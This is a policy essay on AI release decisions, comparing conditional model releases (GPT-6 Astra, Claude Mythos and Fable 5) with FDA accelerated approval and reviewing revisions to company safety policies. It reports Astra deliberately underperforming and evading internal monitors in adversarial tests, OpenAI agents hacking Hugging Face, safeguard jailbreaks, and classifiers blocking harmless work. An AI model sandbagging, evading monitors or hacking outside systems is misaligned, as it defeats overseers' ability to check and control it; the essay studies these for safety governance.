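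Errors are unavoidable when the group is small. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the people with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a billion weekly users showed these signs, it would correctly flag about 1.4 million people and wrongly flag about 10 million, so seven out of eight flagged users would not belong to the group. At that error rate, a mild response such as a more careful tone or a helpline number might be acceptable, but locking the account or calling the police would not be.

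This is a good reason to protect people in crisis through the ordinary settings wherever possible. If the model responds safely to a suicidal message from anyone, the developer doesn't need a list of suicidal users. However, the model could become overcautious and answer every sad remark with a helpline number. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the safety summaries, so extra care in rare cases need not make ordinary replies worse. The developer should still measure unnecessary refusals and set a limit on those too.

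A company could also weaken the rule through its choice of groups. It could merge teenagers with young adults so that the average passes, or define a crisis so narrowly that only the easiest cases count. Publishing the definitions before testing would expose this, and outside clinicians and children's groups are better placed than the company to judge whether the definitions are reasonable. However, each added group creates another chance of rejecting a good model and may require more personal data. A group should have its own minimum when there is evidence that its members face a much higher or more serious risk, and when the developer can test their conversations without having to identify them in real life.

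## Conditional release between the two levels

After a "consider" result, an AI developer can keep the model inside the company and test it further, much as a clinical team would collect more data. The developer can also release the model to some people, or with some functions switched off, and decide about the rest later.

Restrictions reduce a risk of known size if the developer knows that the model lies between the minimal and target levels, but if nobody knows whether the model meets the minimum, they have to keep the risk acceptable even if the model is as bad as the evidence allows. In the earlier example, 1 in 100,000 users attempts a serious cyberattack. Suppose the developer will tolerate 100 successful attackers but knows only that its safeguards stop between 90% and 99% of attempts. A general release to a billion users could let 1,000 attackers succeed, ten times the limit, while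 a release to a million users would let at most one succeed. The developer could therefore release the model to a million people without knowing exactly how good its safeguards are, provided that it kept attackers from being overrepresented among them.

### Conditional approval of drugs

Medicines regulators treat known dangers and thin evidence differently. They can restrict the distribution of a drug with a known danger, as the American scheme for isotretinoin does. That scheme needs no end date, because more research would not make isotretinoin safe in pregnancy.

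The FDA's accelerated approval, which dates from the HIV epidemic, lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on limited evidence. The drug must improve a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA grants full approval. Otherwise, the drug is supposed to leave the market. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation is similar but lasts one year, so the company must apply annually to renew it.

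The United States has used accelerated approval long enough to show how often the condition matters. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer uses approved up to 2022. Mauro (2024) reports on a study of 46 cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up.

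| Approvals | Full approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 344 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 167 cancer uses | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 cancer drugs followed for over five years | 63% | 22% | 15% |

About a fifth of the accelerated approvals that reached an outcome ended in withdrawal, so full approval is not automatic. But in the study that Mauro describes, only 20 of the 46 drugs had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, and 29 received full approval. At least nine therefore received it without such evidence. If a regulator can accept another surrogate at the second stage, the condition is weaker than it looks. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model with restrictions because it refuses test prompts, then lifting the restrictions because it refuses a new set of test prompts, without checking what users do with it.

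The process is also slow. For the cancer uses, the median time to full approval was 3.1 years. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, during which patients took drugs that did not deserve approval. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). Friends of Cancer Research finds that both full approvals and withdrawals have become quicker over time. Part of that improvement may not be real, since a drug approved in 2021 is counted only if its outcome came quickly.

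Confirmatory trials are delayed partly because patients have little reason to join one once they can get the drug without it. Congress changed the rules in late 2022, after the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm led three of the agency's advisers to resign. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants approval, companies must report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the agency can withdraw a drug more quickly. To count as under way, a trial needs a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and patients already enrolling.

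Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 more years of life, about three and a half months each. Those patients had severe illnesses and few alternatives, and the people who took the risk were the ones who might benefit. A restricted AI release has a similar justification when it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get an equally capable model. The justification is weaker when the main benefit is that customers get a better assistant a few weeks sooner.

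### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publicly disclosed something like a "consider" result for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, citing a White House official, that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

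OpenAI paused only some of its training, and for more than one reason. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads had not resumed. The new monitoring increased the computing needed for the activity it covered by about 20%. The large run restarted on 28 August.

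On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Its experts had told the model to attack a widely used browser, without suggesting how. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and adapted the attack to the official release after another 12. In tests by Irregular, an outside company, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence was slightly mixed, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

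In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. It published the system card on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it within days.

OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions restricted to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. The restriction made a large difference to what most people could do with the model. The OpenAI system card reports that with standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a software flaw is usable. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's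 own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

### Evidence and drawbacks

The main published figure for misuse is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in the cyber jailbreak tests. The system card gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, whose width suggests roughly 350 prompts. According to the card, the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Such prompts will naturally work less well on a new model, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist the attackers used in training.

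OpenAI also tested the model together with the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Its automated searches found some new jailbreaks, and it added protections against them. Four private testing companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These tests are better evidence for a release decision than the refusal rate, but the card gives no attack-campaign success rate that could be compared with a minimal level.

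OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating thoughts there. In tests that instructed it to evade oversight, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these tests were adversarial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. This is reassuring about how the model usually behaves, but less so about the conditional release, because OpenAI needs monitoring to know when to tighten the restrictions.

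The safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. In biology, the outside tester SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

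### Which pass marks existed beforehand

OpenAI does not appear to have published a minimum refusal rate, or any other numerical pass mark for Astra's safeguards, before releasing the model. Its public test, set out in 2025, was that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The system card summarises a confidential report on the safeguards, which may contain the efficacy thresholds that the framework requires. If so, OpenAI could have held itself to a numerical standard, but nobody outside the company could check.

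The card does give numerical thresholds for biology. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, Astra scored 56%, against an indicative threshold of 31%, which is about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High and none of the four for Critical, but three of the Critical tests were new, and their preliminary thresholds appeared in the same document as Astra's results. The cybersecurity tests have no such thresholds. All these numbers measure how dangerous the model's abilities are, so even a complete set would not have shown how good the safeguards had to be.

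A 91.5% result could justify very different decisions depending on the missing number. The table applies the rule from the earlier examples, with its 90% and 10% conditions, to 30 failures in 350 prompts. The levels are hypothetical, and far looser than those for ordinary requests because every prompt is an attack.

| Minimal and target failure rates | Probability of meeting the minimum | Probability of meeting the target | Verdict |
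|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 8% | Over 99% | About a third | Go |
| 12% and 5% | About 97% | Under 1% | Intermediate |
| 10% and 5% | About 80% | Under 1% | No-go |

All three pairs of levels would have sounded reasonable in August. A company that chooses one after seeing the result can reach whichever verdict it prefers, perhaps without noticing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had used a restricted release earlier in the year. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, large technology companies and over 40 other organisations would use it to find flaws in important software. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It said it would need safeguards that detected and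 blocked the most dangerous outputs of models of this class before releasing them more widely, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had developed them either.

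Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product, attributed the timing to the company "feeling more confident" in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them, and testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking them. The statement of 2 June may have been too pessimistic. But its readers could not have guessed that a general release was a week away, because Anthropic had published no measure of how much the safeguards still had to improve.

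The release itself was well designed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes two forms of the same underlying model. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions, so most users lost little. The classifiers also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. In over 1,000 hours, outsiders paid to attack the safeguards found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

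OpenAI released Astra in broadly the same way, with a general version for the public and a stronger one for vetted defenders. By October, Anthropic had turned its own arrangement into a standing programme with three tiers of access, and the original partners moved into it.

### What a conditional release should specify

A conditional release is more than a delayed approval only if some possible result would prevent a full release. The developer therefore has to state the terms before the conditional release starts, while the result is still unknown.

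The developer should state who gets access, to which functions, how it will tell these people from others, and what it will measure. Refusals in another round of tests are a useful but surrogate measure, so at least one measure should come from real use, such as the number of accounts caught making serious attempts at misuse or the number of attacks traced to the model. If the release is meant to help defenders, the developer should count the flaws they have repaired. By June, Anthropic thought that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so a count of flaws found would have exaggerated progress.

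The terms also need cut-offs for widening and withdrawing access. The developer can widen access when the ordinary conditions for "go" are met. If it sets a limit of 10% on the share of expert attack campaigns that succeed, 21 failed campaigns in a row would give it 90% confidence that the true share is below the limit. It should accept weaker evidence for withdrawing access, because waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. But frequent checks produce false alarms. If a developer checks every week for 90 days, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 49% chance of at least one. Cutting the overall chance to 5% would mean allowing each check only about 0.4%, which would make real problems harder to spot. The developer should probably keep the sensitive checks and respond to a first alarm with a temporary restriction and a fresh test, withdrawing access only if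 the second test confirms the problem.

Finally, the release needs a deadline for the evidence. If the evidence has not arrived by then, access should shrink or lapse by default unless the developer publishes a reason to extend it. The European annual renewal works roughly this way. Without this default, a developer gains by never finishing the study. A drug company can take years over a confirmatory trial, but an AI developer should have only weeks or months, since a newer model will probably have replaced the old one if the study takes longer.

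The table compares these terms with what the FDA and the two developers announced.

| Term | Accelerated approval since 2022 | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Patients with the approved condition | About 50 organisations | The public, with a weaker model for risky topics | The public, with advanced cyber functions for vetted testers |
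| What is measured | Benefit in a confirmatory trial | Flaws found and fixed | Jailbreaks and false alarms | Jailbreaks, misaligned actions and false alarms |
| What widens access | Verified benefit | Better safeguards, with no stated standard | Better safeguards, with no stated standard | More precise safeguards and stronger verification, with no stated standard |
| What withdraws it | Failure to verify the benefit | Not stated | Not stated | Bans for individual accounts; nothing stated for the model |
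| By when | Agreed completion date, with reports every 180 days | Report within 90 days; no date for wider access | No date for narrowing the safeguards | Not stated |

The developers were fairly precise about who got access, but vague about almost everything that should happen afterwards. They did meet one of the requirements Congress added for drugs, by starting the follow-up at release. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside users when it released Astra, and Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate attacks. But the companies did not say which findings would change the terms of release.

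### Leaked access

Restricting access works only if unauthorised people are kept out. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, called a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

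Widening a programme makes leaks more likely even if every new member is careful. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is about 87%. To bring the risk back to 39% with 200 organisations, the developer would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.25%, so security requirements should tighten as the programme grows.

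A developer should also assume that some unauthorised people will get access, and plan how to detect and stop them quickly. A few curious people with access for a day are much less dangerous than a criminal group with access for months. The terms could set a maximum time for detecting unauthorised use, and the developer could test this by asking trusted outsiders to try to gain access. If the developer took weeks to notice them, the programme would not qualify for expansion.

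### The cost of withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

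The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

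Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the government overreacted. But officials who hear of a possible flaw in a very capable hacking tool cannot know at first how serious it is, so a short suspension can be reasonable while they find out. The larger failure was that nobody had agreed beforehand which findings would justify a suspension or what evidence would end it.

Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others can find them. The June case would presumably score low on the first. Developers and governments could use these scores as withdrawal conditions if they set the action for each score in advance. For a low score, the developer might have to make a repair within a set time. For a middling score, it might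 have to send all cyber requests to an older model, and it would take the whole model offline only for the highest scores. An outside body should do the scoring, since the developer loses money whenever the score is high.

Graduated steps would also make withdrawal more believable. If the only step is to cut off hundreds of millions of people, a company and its customers will look for reasons not to take it. Developers can further reduce the disruption by keeping the previous model running and telling business customers from the start that some functions are provisional.

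### Downloadable weights

None of these terms can work once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can copy the weights, so the developer cannot choose who gets access, and it receives no record of what people do with the model on their own computers. A licence that forbids misuse will not deter someone already planning a crime. Users can run the model without the classifiers and account checks that protect a hosted version, and they can retrain it, which may remove its refusals. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies.

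A leak of a hosted model's weights would have the same effect. This is a reason to require much stronger security for the weights than for ordinary accounts, where the company can cancel a stolen password within minutes. OpenAI did this when it encrypted Astra's weights.

Downloadable models also limit how long other developers' restrictions remain useful. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Once an equally capable model is free to download, attackers no longer need the restricted one, so keeping it from ordinary users protects few people. Until then, the restriction is useful if defenders use the time to repair their software, which is another reason to give a programme like Glasswing a deadline.

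A developer that wants to publish weights can release a hosted version first and use it as the confirmatory study. Good results would be necessary but not sufficient, because they would show how the model behaves with safeguards that users of the published weights could remove. The developer would also have to show that the model without those safeguards meets the minimal level, even after skilled testers have retrained it to be as dangerous as they can make it. Until then, a developer with a "consider" result has to keep the weights private.

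## Whether levels set in advance are kept

A company that sets a minimal level before testing a model can still lower it when the model falls short. In the earlier test with 500 prompts, a model exactly at the minimal level has a 6.5% chance of a "go" and a 15.2% chance of a "consider". If the company decides after seeing the results that "consider" is good enough, the chance of a wrongful release rises to almost 22%. Choosing the test afterwards also raises this chance. If the company runs five independent tests of this kind and counts only the best result, a model at the minimal level on all five gets a "go" about 29% of the time.

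Setting the levels and tests in advance, and keeping to them, prevents both problems. It also settles disputes before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. Before the tests, a safety team and a sales team can argue about how many successful jailbreaks are tolerable in general, whereas afterwards they would be arguing about whether to cancel a launch. If the company publishes its levels, outsiders can compare them with the results without trusting the company's account of the decision.

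### What holds drug developers to their plans

Several arrangements make it hard to change the criteria set in advance for a large clinical trial. The sponsor registers the trial's main outcome in a public database before the first patient joins, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that skip this step. Statisticians write the analysis plan before they learn which patients received which treatment. In many large trials, an independent committee monitors early results that the sponsor can't see and recommends stopping if they cross a boundary set in the protocol. A regulator who earns nothing from the drug decides whether the company may sell it.

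Registering a trial's main outcome in advance seems to matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration became common in the later period, so researchers could no longer pick the outcome with the most favorable result unnoticed. However, existing treatments had also improved, which made further gains harder to find.

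Registering a plan does not ensure that it is followed. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans and found discrepancies in 58 that called for a correction. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Outsiders could detect the changes because the original plans were public, but they could not force a correction.

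The two-threshold rule itself has almost none of this protection. Target product profiles are voluntary, companies can revise them at any time, and most stay confidential. A team that begins another trial despite its own "stop" does not have to disclose the "stop" outside the company. The regulator will still judge the finished drug, which limits the harm to patients.

In early 2019, Thömmes and colleagues surveyed people in the pharmaceutical industry about how they use quantitative decision rules, and 101 responded, 54 of them statisticians. About two thirds said that teams always or almost always follow the rules they set before a trial, and 62% said the same of decisions about a whole development programme. Only 20% to 30% said that all trial teams in their organisation use the same method, so in most companies the choice of rule is open to negotiation.

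The survey also shows where decision-makers have discretion. Decisions on a programme often take weeks or more than a month after the results arrive, and most statisticians said they combine different sources of information informally. Study teams usually make trial decisions themselves, and external committees take part much less often. About 60% of the statisticians said that statisticians take part in trial decisions, but only 35% of the other respondents agreed.

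The real rate of compliance is probably lower than two thirds, because two statistical societies distributed the questionnaire, people who like such methods were more likely to answer it, and respondents were describing their own companies. The answers also do not show whether teams deviate by dropping drugs that earned a "go", which wastes good candidates, or by pursuing drugs that earned a "stop", which exposes more patients to poor ones. Still, a sizeable minority in the industry that developed the rule could not say that teams reliably keep to it. AI developers have more money at stake in each decision and no regulator reviewing the result, so there is little reason to expect them to do better unaided.

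### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. For each capability threshold, the policy required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic promised to pause if they were not ready in time.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, whose history Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct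 them.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept the safeguards already in place. It also dropped the threshold for AI that can do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks earlier, it had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The next threshold is far higher and requires AI to double the pace of progress.

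Anthropic defended the change partly by pointing to the policy's record. Having to meet ASL-3, the first of the stricter levels, had pushed the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had met that standard at reasonable cost. Anthropic argued that the later levels would be harder to meet, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would likely need government help. The company could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

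Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objected to the old policy's incentives. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally, a great sacrifice with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. He wanted ambitious but achievable goals, and a risk assessment that staff could write honestly because no single finding would halt the company.

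Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. His main objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that the new policy requires nothing before a release. Anthropic promises a "strong argument" for safety in some circumstances, but it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The old levels were valuable to outsiders because the company had to keep to them, even if this proved expensive, or admit that it had not. Mowshowitz also worried that a company with no duty to pause would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

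Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change, because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest account of its constraints was better than a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each model added little risk, even when that was false. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability.

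The distinction between minimal and target levels helps with this dispute, because "ambitious but achievable" describes a target well but is a poor test for a minimum. A minimum should depend on how much harm is tolerable, whether or not anyone can yet meet it. If no drug for a disease reaches the minimal level, the developer has no product, and it does not conclude that the minimum was badly designed. Karnofsky was right that the old policy made one set of safeguards serve as both a work plan and a condition for going ahead. Anthropic could have separated the two and kept both, but it kept only the work plan, as its Roadmap, and moved the condition into non-binding recommendations.

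The collective action problem is a better defence, since a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk. Karnofsky's point about incentives is also sound, and it applies to any rule with serious consequences. It seems a stronger reason to have someone else do the measuring than to remove the consequences.

### Smaller revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its rules, which makes it easier to criticise than companies that revise theirs quietly. The small revisions in the log are as instructive as the large one. In 2024, the company found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the testing worse. That may well be true, but the company still loosened a limit after missing it.

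In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It began applying the standard later that month. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably less than double the pace of progress, and models will reach the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose.

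Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to Mowshowitz, the February version covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current test is whether a model can replace the scarce experts that such a project needs. It is hard to say which is stricter, because a model might help a team of experts a lot without replacing any of them, or replace an expert without making a weapon on that scale possible.

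OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated each danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. This was close to a minimal safety level, though expressed in words. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower ratings, saying they played no part in its day-to-day work. It also replaced the condition for release with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and added the clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

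The timing of the revision was convenient for OpenAI, which had reported two months earlier that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have made them High. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, with additional safeguards. The old rule might also have allowed this release if OpenAI had judged that the safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. But OpenAI would have had to publish that judgement as a rating, which critics could have compared with earlier models' ratings.

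### Bad levels and inconvenient ones

A company may revise a level to fix a bad definition, which improves the rule, or to allow a release that the level would have stopped, which defeats the rule's purpose. Companies will describe both kinds of revision as improvements, so outsiders need evidence other than the stated reason to tell which kind was made.

| Revision | Evidence that the level was badly defined | Evidence that it was about to bind |
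|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Staff had understood the standard in different ways | The company began applying it that month |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to pause | Thresholds proved ambiguous; Karnofsky had sought changes for about a year | The company saw no way to meet the next requirements alone |
| Anthropic, April 2026: research threshold clarified | Readers found two meanings | Little; models seemed far from doubling the pace of progress |
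| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons threshold reworded | The company's own statement | None published |
| OpenAI, April 2025: lower ratings removed | The ratings played no operational part | Models were close to High in biology |

The timing of a revision is weak evidence that a company changed its safety levels to allow a release, though it is the most obvious clue. Mowshowitz puts the gap between new models at about two months. At that pace, about a quarter of revisions would fall in the two weeks before a release even if the company chose their dates at random.

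A complaint is better evidence if staff recorded it before any model came near the level, because then a test result cannot have prompted it. Karnofsky began pressing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared, which counts against the idea that one awkward test result prompted the change. But part of his complaint was that the higher levels would eventually force the company to stop. Anthropic was equally open about this, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Both explanations are therefore true of version 3.0, because the thresholds were ambiguous and the safeguards attached to them were going to constrain the company.

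A company that finds a level ambiguous can write a clearer one, as Anthropic did in April 2026. When a company instead replaces a specific requirement with a phrase such as "strong argument", ambiguity cannot be the whole reason, because the new wording is more ambiguous than the old. The direction of several revisions can also help show why they were made. If errors in the original levels were equally likely to make them too strict or too lenient, five revisions in a row would all loosen the rules only about 3% of the time.

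The most direct way for a company to test a revised rule would be to keep applying the old one as well and publish the results under both for the next few models. If the results always agreed, the revision was harmless. If the new rule allowed a release that the old one would have blocked, the company would have to defend that release, which is much harder than defending a general preference for flexibility. No developer seems to have done this.

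Karnofsky objects that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rigid commitments years in advance. A developer can mostly answer this objection by freezing its levels for one model at a time. It would fix them when the final evaluations begin, and any later loosening would apply only to the next model. Similarly, drug sponsors can amend a trial protocol while the results are still hidden, but a change made afterwards counts for little. If new models arrive every two months, a badly chosen level would stay in force for about two months. The developer could still tighten a level at any time, because the freeze is meant only to stop it from loosening levels to justify a release.

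### The pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model and stopped the general release of new ones. Some headlines treated these separate steps as one. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the release pause would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harmful activity.

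No published level appears to have triggered either step. Amodei wrote of the training delay that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He added that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic therefore raised its standard and then found that it fell short. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, though since April it has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit.

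OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year had different causes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Pause in 2026 | What set it off | Had the company published the level beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training, July | A security incident | No level involved |
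| OpenAI, some work on Astra, August | Possible Critical capability in cybersecurity | Yes, but not the safeguards it would require |
| Anthropic, training, November | A newly adopted standard for security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic, general release, November | Inadequate systems for flagging misuse | No |

The August case is the best evidence that a level set in advance can change what a developer does. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, and it acted before it was certain that Astra qualified. However, it had never specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so it was writing them while already applying the threshold.

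Anthropic's pause required a sacrifice, which makes it more credible than a statement of concern. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The commercial penalty was not obvious at first. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, as Ortutay notes, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement.

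The pause weakens the prediction that a company without a binding promise would never consider stopping. It does not show that Anthropic would stop when a competitor was about to overtake it, or that it will wait until its safeguards are good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but makes a more basic objection. He argues that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

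One of Anthropic's other measures is easier to check. Amodei thinks the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. That is at most a quarter as long, but it is fixed in advance, and anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited. Anthropic could announce an equally plain condition for resuming general release, such as the minimum share of expert misuse campaigns that its monitoring must catch in an outside test.

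### Who can hold a developer to its levels

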